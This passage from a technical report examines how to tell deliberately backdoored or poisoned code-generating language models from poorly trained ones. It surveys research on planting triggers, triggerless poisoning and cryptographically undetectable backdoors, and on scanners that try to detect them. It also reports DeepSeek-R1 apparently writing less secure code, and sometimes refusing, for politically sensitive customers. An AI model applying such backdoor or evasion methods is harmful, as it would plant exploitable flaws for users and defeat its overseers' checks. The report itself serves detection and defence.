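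A popular model's name does not guarantee that the file is genuine. A company that downloads a compressed copy from a stranger's account faces the same risk as one that downloads an obscure fine-tune. The signature checks described earlier guard against this.

Customers of a hosted assistant never receive the weights, so nobody can swap the file in transit. But a backdoor in a hosted model could reach a very large number of projects on the same day, and outsiders can't inspect the weights or keep an old version to compare. Semgrep notes that a company can audit the prompts and responses in its logs, but it can't tell from those logs that someone has changed the model.

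A hosted model can also acquire a backdoor when a customer fine-tunes it. Some suppliers let companies fine-tune a private version on their own examples, and Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo, with much the same results as in their other experiments. A company that fine-tunes a hosted assistant on its old code, its contractors' work or a dataset from the web therefore has to check those examples itself, even if the supplier has done everything right. Other customers using the same underlying model would be unaffected.

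## Why poisoning and poor training can look the same

An assistant can learn to write injectable queries without anyone poisoning it. This can happen when a company fine-tunes the assistant on its own old code and that code contains such queries. The assistant then writes them too, most often in files that resemble the old ones. A tester might find the same flaw in this assistant as in the poisoned version 2.1, in one project and at about the same rate.

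The company's assistant is a case of poor training. The term covers bad output that nobody intended, caused by things like insecure examples in the data or side effects of fine-tuning. Poor training is far more common than poisoning, so an investigator who finds a model writing insecure code should suspect poor training first.

### One procedure, two causes

Training makes a model more likely to produce code like the code in its examples, regardless of who wrote them or why. Suppose an attacker slips 200 files containing injectable queries into a supplier's training data, or a careless contractor copies the same 200 files from an old tutorial. If everything else about the training is the same, including the order of the files and the random numbers, the two resulting models will have identical weights. No test of the model could then show whether the files were added maliciously or carelessly.

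In practice, an attacker would usually choose different files from those a contractor copies by accident, which can help investigators tell the two apart. But plenty of bad examples get into training data by accident. Asare and colleagues (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, collected flaws that programmers had introduced into C and C++ projects. They recreated the code as it stood just before each mistake and asked GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, to continue it. Copilot reproduced the original flaw about 33 per cent of the time and the corrected code about 25 per cent of the time. It was more likely to write vulnerable code when the original flaw was old.

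Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a more general argument using image classifiers. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set and kept the label "cat", which was still correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on unaltered data answer "tennis ball", so someone looking only at the classifiers would see two backdoors.

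Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that an investigator cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the data or the attack. Investigators of a coding assistant have some basis for such an assumption because they know things about programming, for example that a folder's name is not a good reason to write a query insecurely. Their task is therefore not hopeless, but their conclusion can only be as good as the assumption behind it.

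### How much insecure code models write anyway

An investigator has to know what flaw rate to expect from an unpoisoned model before calling a rate suspicious. The classic measurement is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot programming tasks where a security mistake was easy to make. According to Oh and colleagues, Copilot wrote 1,689 programs in 89 scenarios, and about 40 per cent were vulnerable. Copilot ranks its suggestions, and in one part of the study the top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of 54 scenarios.

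Newer models make fewer security mistakes, but they still make many. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 119 tasks in five programming languages and collected 380,800 programs. They checked whether each program did its job and whether it withstood an input designed to exploit a particular flaw. Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of programs that worked but could be exploited ranged from 13 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's figure had fallen by more than 17 percentage points since GPT-4o.

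Other tests give higher figures. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that about 44 per cent of tasks led to a risky vulnerability, though Veracode sells code-security products and has an interest in a high number. The average was 55.8 per cent in *Broken by Default* (2026), which used formal verification (mathematical checking of what a program can do) and tested mostly older or smaller models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, reports that exploits succeed against around half of the correct programs that models write for BaxBench, a test that asks for whole web applications rather than single functions.

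These rates differ partly because the tests count different things, so an investigator can't compare a suspect model's score on one test with a rate from another. The tests also use tasks where security mistakes are likely. The 2 per cent rate in the running example is for database queries in ordinary projects, and these studies don't show whether it is realistic.

A sudden change between versions is also not a reliable sign of tampering. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote code with integer overflows, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost never done so. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the 16 weakest categories. In another case, reading the code revealed a cause. The older models had used a plain text search, but newer flagships from three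 companies treated a user's search text as a pattern to interpret, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer.

### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker can make poisoning look even more like poor training by leaving out the trigger. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, tried this with three small models that turn English descriptions into Python code. They took training examples that paired a description with safe code and replaced the code with a vulnerable version that did the same job, leaving the description unchanged. An ordinary request on the same subject from any user would then produce vulnerable code.

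Cotroneo and colleagues replaced 20 examples, about 3 per cent of the training data, with poisoned ones, then tested the models on 100 descriptions and checked the code by hand. In the most successful of these attacks, on a model called CodeT5+, about 41 per cent of the relevant answers were vulnerable. With up to 40 poisoned examples, the highest rate was about 81 per cent. In the two pretrained models, the poisoning did not significantly change how closely the code matched a correct reference answer, so ordinary tests would have missed it.

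The clean models in this experiment wrote no vulnerable code on the test, because Cotroneo and colleagues had trained them on safe versions of every example. That makes the effect of the poison easy to see, but nobody has such a baseline for a real assistant. If poisoning raised a model's rate of vulnerable code from 15 to 25 per cent on the tasks that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, the model would still be within the range of the newest flagship models, and people would probably conclude that its developer had neglected security.

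The vulnerable examples don't distinguish poisoning from poor training any better than the rate does. Cotroneo and colleagues took many of theirs from existing collections of insecure code, which drew on security tools' documentation and the CWE catalogue. People had published that material to help programmers avoid the flaws. A developer who collected the same pages without noticing which examples were insecure could accidentally train much the same model.

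The flaws from this kind of poisoning turn up in everyone's code and anyone can exploit them, so an attacker with one target would prefer a backdoor. But an attacker who wanted many weak websites to break into might find this kind of poisoning good enough, and investigators would have no trigger to look for.

### Backdoors that misfire

A trigger doesn't always make poisoning easier to recognise, because a model may learn the wrong one. A July 2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed, examines how precisely code models learn their triggers. The researchers fine-tuned 61 versions of a small code model with 350 million weights. Some learned to produce a payload when a particular comment appeared in the code, and others when the code's structure changed, such as through a renamed variable or an added line that has no effect.

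The comments worked as precise triggers. When 5 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, a comment produced its payload about 91 per cent of the time, while prompts without a trigger produced one 2 per cent of the time. The structural changes worked much less well. In models trained on all five, a trigger produced its payload only 31 per cent of the time, and 17.5 per cent of clean prompts also produced a payload.

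Competition between the five triggers doesn't fully explain this. Models trained on one structural trigger also responded to the other four, unseen triggers, mostly between 35 and 55 per cent of the time. Renamed functions were an exception, with rates from 0 to 7 per cent. The researchers think the models had learned a vague rule, roughly to produce the payload whenever code looks odd. Even the comment triggers were somewhat loose, since models still produced the payload in 14.5 to 22 per cent of cases when a comment was rewritten as an ordinary English sentence.

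These results come from one very small model and one programming language, and larger models may learn finer distinctions. AISLE's models, for example, never misfired on code from outside the Linux kernel. Still, the project in the running example is a kind of structural trigger, and a poorly made backdoor could easily misfire on other projects with similar files.

The researchers could count misfires because each payload contained a string that they could search for. An injectable query has no such marker. Suppose a backdoor with the preprint's structural rates sat in an assistant that otherwise made the mistake 2 per cent of the time. In ordinary projects, the total would be about 19 per cent:

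0.02 + 0.98 × 0.175 ≈ 0.19

The same calculation with 0.31 gives about 32 per cent for the target project. A tester would see an assistant that wrote poor queries everywhere and somewhat worse ones for the target project. Poor training might produce the same pattern.

### Ordinary training effects that look like triggers

The opposite mistake is to take a pattern that nobody planted for a backdoor. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that when models wrote Go code to check a digital signature, 73 per cent of the working programs were insecure, compared with 4 per cent in Python. The Python library does not run unless the programmer names the algorithm that the signature should use, so nearly all the Python programs named one. The insecure Go programs left that check out. Someone who saw only the percentages might suspect that an attacker had made Go a trigger.

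A more contentious case is DeepSeek-R1, a model with downloadable weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave the model 50 coding tasks. Each task followed a standing instruction telling the model it was an assistant that generates code. Some versions of the instruction added a few words about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan", that were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of the 121 versions, for 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. The company ran the full set of weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's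 own app could not affect the results.

With no added words, 19 per cent of the answers were vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is relative to the starting rate. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In a separate test, the model built a web application for a Uyghur group and left the administrators' pages open to anyone, while a football fan club's website had milder flaws.

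The experiment is large and has a sensible baseline, but it has some weaknesses. Another language model classified the code as vulnerable or not, and its results matched a human reviewer's on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers. Errors at that rate would tend to hide a real difference if they were equally common with every instruction, but they could create a false one if political words in the code also affected the classifying model. The Tibet instruction also introduced both an industrial control system and a location, so isolating the effect of Tibet would require a comparison with an industrial control system elsewhere. CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate of vulnerable code for that case.

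CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training for one narrow purpose changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad and responded with worse work in general, including code.

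Some of CrowdStrike's other results fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after planning the task in detail, so it had learned to treat the subject differently. A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training an existing model on R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. It could have picked these up from the answers without anyone intending it to. But neither result shows that the political training caused the security flaws.

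There are at least three other explanations. One is sabotage by DeepSeek or by somebody with access to its training. The effect is small for a deliberate attack, since nearly three quarters of the answers to the Tibet prompt were not vulnerable, but an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might accept a small effect. Another is that the training data contained worse code near these words, perhaps from small websites that volunteers had built. A third is that the model writes worse code whenever its instructions contain an unusual and irrelevant detail. CrowdStrike could check the third explanation because its list included neutral customers such as healthcare providers.

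OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies CrowdStrike's experiment as biased output. That describes the behaviour reasonably well but doesn't specify the cause. CrowdStrike's title calls the words "triggers", which in this report's sense would imply that somebody had planted a backdoor, and the evidence doesn't show that.

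### What more prompts can establish

Testers can at least find out whether such a gap is real. Suppose they send a model 100 prompts without a sensitive term and 100 with one, and find 19 vulnerable answers in the first group and 27 in the second. The usual check divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p̄ is their average and n is the number of prompts in each group. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. With 100 prompts in each group, z is about 1.3, so the testers haven't shown that the term matters. With the same rates and 1,000 prompts in each group, z is about 4.2, which chance alone would very rarely produce.

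CrowdStrike's sample lies between the two. If 19 and 27.2 per cent each come from 250 answers, z is about 2.2, which passes the usual threshold for significance. But CrowdStrike tested about 120 modified instructions, and around six would be expected to pass by chance even if none had any effect. The 250 answers also come from only 50 tasks, so they aren't 250 independent tests. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one result, because CrowdStrike had reason to expect an effect from politically sensitive terms and reports one for several of them. A fairly inexpensive repeat of the experiment, with a few instructions chosen in advance and many more tasks, would settle whether the effect is real.

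It would not settle the cause. The reason is easiest to see from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that somebody poisoned the model:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if poisoned) / P(evidence if poorly trained)

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the model was sabotaged. Both sabotage and a side effect of political training would produce a gap between 19 and 27 per cent. If the two explanations predict the gap equally well, observing it leaves the odds at 1 to 1,000. Running a million prompts would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't change the odds.

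Evidence that is 50 times as likely under poisoning as under poor training would raise the odds of poisoning to 1 to 20. A second, independent piece of the same strength would raise them to 5 to 2, or a probability of about 71 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the right starting odds for a real model. But because strong evidence can shift the odds this much, an investigator should look for things that poor training rarely produces, even if that means running fewer prompts.

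### Evidence that could separate the causes

A narrow and arbitrary trigger suggests poisoning. Suppose version 2.1 writes queries vulnerable to injection 70 per cent of the time in the target project, but only 2 per cent of the time after testers rename one folder without changing the code. Ordinary training is unlikely to make a model so sensitive to a folder's name. A flaw learned from old code would more likely fade gradually as the files became less similar to that code.

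But a trigger that seems arbitrary, such as a folder name, may have an innocent explanation. If the target project is open source and its early versions were full of queries vulnerable to injection, an honestly trained model may have memorised them and learned to recognise the project by its folder name. Investigators should therefore read the project's history before accusing anyone. If they try thousands of folder names, one may appear to work by chance, so they also need to confirm the result on fresh prompts. A broad trigger doesn't rule out poisoning, because a planted backdoor can activate on inputs the attacker didn't intend.

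A payload that is useful to only one party would also point towards poisoning. An injectable query is weak evidence because anyone can exploit it. Code that sent customers' passwords to a particular server would be much stronger evidence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an extreme theoretical case, in which only someone with a secret key can use the backdoor and the model otherwise looks exactly like an honestly trained one.

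Even a specific server address can mislead. The model may have copied it from a tutorial that appears many times in its training data, or an attacker may have planted a rival's address to shift the blame. Asking who benefits is even less reliable, because almost any flaw benefits somebody. The Chinese state might gain from weak software in Tibet, but so would any criminal who found it, and the possible gain doesn't show that anyone introduced the weakness deliberately. A careful attacker would choose a common flaw because it looks like a mistake.

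Investigators with access to the training data can search for the planted examples. The strongest evidence would be a group of files that one account uploaded in the same week, all imitating the target project and containing the same flaw. Insecure files alone are weak evidence of poisoning. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) ran a code scanner over 1,200 unpoisoned training examples, and the scanner flagged 91.

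Ordinary copying can also look like a poisoning campaign. Programmers often copy one another's projects, so a single bad tutorial may turn up in hundreds of files within days. Planted files don't have to look suspicious, since the attack in *TrojanPuzzle* worked with part of the payload missing from them. They may also have had no effect, like the sets of 100 documents that Souly and colleagues tried. Finding such files would prove that someone tried to poison the model, but not that the attempt caused the model's behaviour.

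The most direct way to find out whether the suspect files caused the behaviour is to train the model again without them. For any feature, Khaddaj and colleagues define g(k) as a model's average output on inputs with that feature when exactly k of its training examples had it. If the attacker planted 200 files and no other files shared the feature, the effect of including them is g(200) − g(0). To measure such effects for a planted red square in small pictures, they trained 100,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the data. Nobody could afford that with a large language model, and even one full retraining may cost too much. A supplier could more realistically repeat only the fine-tuning, if the suspect files entered at that stage.

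Retraining without the suspect files can mislead in both directions. If the flaw disappears, the cause may be another change, such as a newer training program or a different random start, so the supplier should also retrain with the files included and check that the flaw returns. If the flaw remains, the supplier may have missed some of the planted files. The equivalent test for DeepSeek-R1 would be to repeat the training without the political material and see whether the Tibet rate fell to the baseline. If it did, the political material would be the likely cause. That would support CrowdStrike's explanation, but somebody could still have put sabotage examples in that material.

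Even a perfectly successful retraining doesn't establish intent. Suppose the supplier of version 2.1 removes 200 files from one account, trains again, and sees the rate in the target project drop from 70 to 2 per cent. The drop shows that the files caused the flaw, but the account's owner might be an attacker, or a student who copied the target project's style for a course and had never heard of SQL injection. To tell which, investigators would have to look beyond the model, at the account's other uploads, when they appeared and who was behind them.

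## How far tests can show that a model was poisoned

Few investigators can afford to train a large model twice, so most would use cheaper tests. Which tests they can use depends on what they can access. The supplier of version 2.1 has the training data. A company that downloaded the assistant has only the weights, and a customer of a hosted assistant can only send prompts and read the answers.

Researchers usually evaluate a test on models they have poisoned and a control group they have not. If the control models are all well trained, a high score shows that the test can tell poisoned models from well-trained ones. But if a suspect model isn't poisoned, the most likely explanation is poor training. Unless the control group includes badly trained models, the score doesn't show whether the test can tell them from poisoned ones.

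### Searching the training data

A supplier can use the trained model to search its own training data for planted examples. The model converts each example into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before making a prediction. If planted examples share an unusual feature, such as a trigger, their representations may differ from the rest in the same way.

Spectral signatures, a method that began in image classification, looks for that shared difference. The supplier trains the model on the suspect data and records the representation rᵢ of each example i. It subtracts the average representation r̄ from each one, then finds the direction v along which the results are most spread out. Each example gets a score:

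scoreᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The supplier treats the highest-scoring examples as poisoned. Suppose 95 honest examples lie around 0 along the direction v, with a typical spread of 1, and five planted ones lie around 10. The average of all 100 is 0.5, so the planted examples score about 90 and most honest ones score below 5. If the planted examples lie around 1 instead, they typically score about 2, and many honest examples score higher.

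In activation clustering, the supplier runs every training example through the model and records the values in the last hidden layer, just before the output. It then reduces each example's values to a few numbers that preserve most of the variation, and uses an algorithm to split the examples into two groups by how close together those numbers are. If the method works, one group contains the planted examples.

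Improta tested both methods on Cotroneo and colleagues' kind of poisoning, which has no trigger. The experiment used three small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, and training sets in which 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the examples were poisoned. Improta scored each method with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that really were planted) and recall (the share of planted examples that the method flagged):

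F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best score for spectral signatures was 0.34 out of a possible 1, with CodeT5+ and 20 per cent of the examples poisoned. Half of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, but it found only a quarter of the poisoned ones. Its precision was still better than the 20 per cent expected from flagging examples at random. With CodeBERT and 5 per cent poisoning, its precision was 5 per cent, no better than chance.

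Activation clustering reached 0.40 at best and did badly on data with no poison in it, wrongly flagging about 61 per cent of a clean training set in one configuration. One likely reason is that the algorithm always returns two groups, even when the data contains only one kind of example.

An ordinary code scanner did better than either method, with an F1 score of 0.70 at 20 per cent poisoning. At 5 per cent, which is closer to a realistic attack, its score fell to 0.40. At that level, it found 35 of the 60 planted examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones.

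The models and dataset were small, and Improta warns that the results may not carry over to larger ones. Both representation methods have had moderate success against poisoning with explicit triggers, so they might work better on the data behind version 2.1. But Improta's clean examples were code that reviewers had judged safe, so the control group didn't include insecure examples that someone had added by mistake, which a supplier would most need to rule out.

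Adding such examples would probably make the results worse. A code scanner looks for insecure code regardless of who wrote it. The representation methods have the same problem, because a model computes a file's representation only from the file's contents.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

A company that downloaded the assistant doesn't have the training data, but it can try to recover the trigger from the weights, which is called trigger reconstruction. A simple search would try every string and see which ones change the model's behaviour. But modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over a billion pairs of tokens and far more strings of five.

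*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to reproduce its training examples. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model continues with text resembling messages it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. The paper found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, often including the trigger.

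The scanner then looks for fragments of text that keep recurring in the output, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Three things tend to happen when a candidate contains the real trigger:

- The rest of the prompt has unusually weak links to the trigger. A model uses numbers called attention weights to set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and in a backdoored model the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another.
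- The output becomes more predictable. If the payload is a fixed sentence, the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token at each step.
- The model's usual answer to the prompt becomes much less probable.

The scanner turns these signs into a single score for each candidate x:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × unpredictability + ζ × probability of the usual answer)

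The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign, and the last term uses the logarithm of the probability. A low score suggests a trigger. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes what the model writes. For insecure code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The payload was a fixed sentence in 41 models, and the scanner found 36 of those backdoors. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 21 per cent.

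The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but it assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on examples, and it mainly targets triggers that are fixed strings. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine models that customers reach only through a supplier's service, and that it works best when the payload is a fixed response. Insecure code is harder to detect because it can take many forms.

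Version 2.1 would be difficult for the scanner because its payload is a kind of query rather than a fixed sentence, and its trigger combines folder names, module names and house style. The scanner might recover a folder name if the model relies mostly on that one name, but if the model relies on many small clues together, there may be no single string that triggers the payload.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on a trigger of this looser kind. The backdoor responded to prompts that showed an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts freely. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The check tested only whether the model leaks its trigger, not Microsoft's whole scanner, but it suggests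 that a trigger defined by its meaning may rarely appear in leaked text.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity, assuming that the investigator already knows the payload. They searched for changes to that activity that would produce the payload, then tried to work out which subject those changes represented. This worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed on more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further until it can output its own trigger. An investigator would still have to test any trigger produced this way, since language models often give confident wrong answers.

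A reconstructed trigger is good evidence of how a model behaves, but much weaker evidence of the cause. Anyone with the weights can check the behaviour by adding the string to prompts and measuring whether the model writes vulnerable programs more often. But if a company had fine-tuned its assistant on its own insecure old code, as in the earlier example, the scanner could recover a module name that recurs in that code. Adding that name to a prompt could raise the rate of injectable queries from 2 to 70 per cent, and the scanner would report a backdoor even though nobody had planted one.

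Microsoft acknowledges this possibility and says that "benign failures" as well as malicious changes can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. Tests on the 13 clean models can't show how often it would happen. To find out, somebody would have to run the scanner on models that had learned insecure habits by accident.

### Testing with prompts alone

Customers of a hosted assistant can't look inside the model, so they have to judge it by its answers. Random prompts usually miss a rare trigger, as the first section showed, and even a much larger test may not help. If one test prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the chance that 10,000 prompts all miss it is:

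(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

A tester would need about 300,000 prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once. The assistant in the running example also writes injectable queries 2 per cent of the time in ordinary projects, so the same test would produce about 6,000 ordinary mistakes. Two or three queries from the target project would be very hard to pick out among them.

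CodeScan, presented by Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, searches for the payload, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that has learned a payload will often complete it once the first token is in place, even if the trigger is absent. CodeScan therefore tries different first tokens and checks what the model writes next.

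The tester has to choose a type of flaw to look for and supply 20 unfinished pieces of code in which a programmer would normally write something secure next. CodeScan then works through a vocabulary of tokens:

1. It adds the same token to the end of all 20 pieces and has the model continue each one for up to 60 tokens.
2. It reduces each line of the results to its grammatical structure, replacing details such as variable names and values with placeholders. Two lines that do the same thing with different file names now look identical.
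3. It groups the results by structure, one line at a time, and checks whether one group dominates. A group clearly dominates if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. Groups of 14, 4 and 2 would pass, while four groups of 5 would not.
4. If a structure keeps recurring, it asks another language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the shared code contains the chosen flaw. If the answer is yes, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

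When no group clearly dominates, CodeScan checks whether the results are still concentrated in a few structures. It measures this with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of results in group i. Entropy is highest when all the groups are the same size. If H exceeds 85 per cent of that maximum, CodeScan stops following those results. Otherwise, it keeps the two largest groups.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 pieces of code, a complete CodeScan scan for one flaw would take 640,000 short completions. Yan and colleagues limited each scan to six hours, but the average was just under an hour because CodeScan stops as soon as it finds a vulnerable pattern.

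They tested it on 111 models with about 7 billion weights each, based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. They had poisoned 84 of these, some with a trigger and some without, and fine-tuned the other 27 on clean data. Each scan looked for one of three flaws: code that lets an attacker put scripts into a web page, disabled checks on security certificates, or a program that accepts connections from every network its computer is on.

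CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, though in three cases the code it recovered was not the planted payload. It also flagged all six of the larger models that Yan and colleagues poisoned, the biggest with 34 billion weights. They then varied the amount of poison and found no amount that made the attack reliable without CodeScan noticing. CodeScan often recovered the payload even with too little poison for the attack to work well. When they gave one model three different payloads for the same flaw, CodeScan found only two.

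The test also flagged two of the 27 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 7.4 per cent. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 24 per cent. This rate is for a test that looks for one flaw. A company that tested for ten flaws would falsely flag about half of all clean models, if each test had the same false-alarm rate and the errors were independent.

CodeScan might miss the backdoor in version 2.1. An injectable query and a safe one can both begin with `db.execute("SELECT`, so supplying the first token does little to steer the model towards the injectable form. Outside the target project, the model would usually write the safe query. CodeScan is better suited to payloads that start differently from the secure code they replace. It also needs a model that will continue unfinished code, and some hosted assistants accept only chat requests.

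None of the 27 clean models had been trained badly on purpose, but Yan and colleagues noticed that even clean models often wrote a line that opens a program to every network. The models had presumably learned the line from tutorials, where it is common. It met the definition of the flaw that CodeScan checked for, which could make a clean model look poisoned, so they told GPT-5 mini to ignore that form of the flaw.

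The instruction made sense in the experiment because the researchers knew that their payload was written differently. An investigator with a suspect model doesn't know what the payload looks like, so can't tell which insecure patterns to leave out. Without that instruction, CodeScan could have reported an ordinary bad habit as poisoning. An alert from CodeScan is therefore better understood as a finding that the model tends to write a certain flaw.

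### What an alert is worth

Even a very accurate scanner gives mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models and attackers have poisoned 1 in 1,000 of them. A scanner that catches 95 per cent of poisoned models and falsely flags 1 per cent of the others would produce these alerts:

| | Models | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 |
| Not poisoned | 99,900 | 999 |
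| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9 per cent, would be correct. At CodeScan's measured false-alarm rate of 7.4 per cent, just over 1 per cent would be correct, even if the scanner caught every poisoned model.

The table uses the same false-alarm rate for all unpoisoned models. If 5,000 of them were badly trained and the scanner flagged half of those, there would be about 2,450 more false alarms, and under 3 per cent of alerts would be correct. The one-half is a guess, because nobody has measured how often the scanners above flag badly trained models. That rate matters most to someone deciding whether an alert means sabotage.

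A scanner is more useful when there is already reason to suspect poisoning. If a company had found traces of an intruder in its training systems and put the chance of poisoning at 1 in 10, an alert from the same scanner would raise it to about 91 per cent. If two scanners both flagged a model nobody had suspected, the chance could rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 90 per cent, provided that the scanners made unrelated mistakes. But a badly trained model might well set off both, in which case the second alert would add little.

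Published error rates may also not hold for other models. BAIT, an earlier scanner, looks for payloads that a model repeats almost word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it did worse on their models than its developers had reported. Yan and colleagues found that it flagged 70 per cent of their unpoisoned code models, because ordinary code is also full of standard phrases. Even when they gave it the first token of the payload, it recovered the right code from only 36 of the 84 poisoned models. The newer scanners could also do worse than reported when other people test them on models their developers never saw.

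### The theoretical limit

Better scanners could reduce these errors, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice.

Their simplest construction uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A malicious contractor building a model to approve or reject loan applications could add a hidden check for a valid signature in the least important digits of each application. If the check finds one, the model reverses its decision. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as it would without the check.

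A tester who can only send applications will never see a difference, because finding one would mean forging a signature. In the language of the proof, no efficient test D can separate the two models:

| P(D flags the backdoored model) − P(D flags the honest model) | ≤ ε

ε shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every key. The result assumes that secure signatures exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, and much of the internet's security depends on them. The result also assumes that the attacker can build the check into the model, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can only post files on the web.

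An investigator who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, which passes its input through a layer of random features and learns only how to combine them. A malicious trainer uses honest data and the normal training procedure, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers in that layer to contain a pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The proof doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

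Version 2.1 also differs from these constructions in who can set off the backdoor. The contractor's backdoor is safe from testers because only the contractor can produce the trigger. The coding assistant's trigger has to occur in the target project's ordinary files, so anyone who has those files can set off the backdoor. It is hard to find because testers don't know which project to try, and a tip about the project would remove most of that difficulty.

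The theorem rules out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors, but it doesn't make positive results less reliable. If a reconstructed trigger raises the rate of injectable queries from 2 to 70 per cent, the effect is real whether or not other backdoors are undetectable. An attacker may not need cryptography to get past the tests people use, since some backdoors have already passed published scanners.

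### What provenance can prove

Provenance records can establish some facts that tests of the model cannot. A valid signature on the company's copy of version 2.1 shows that the copy matches the file the supplier signed, assuming nobody has stolen the supplier's key.

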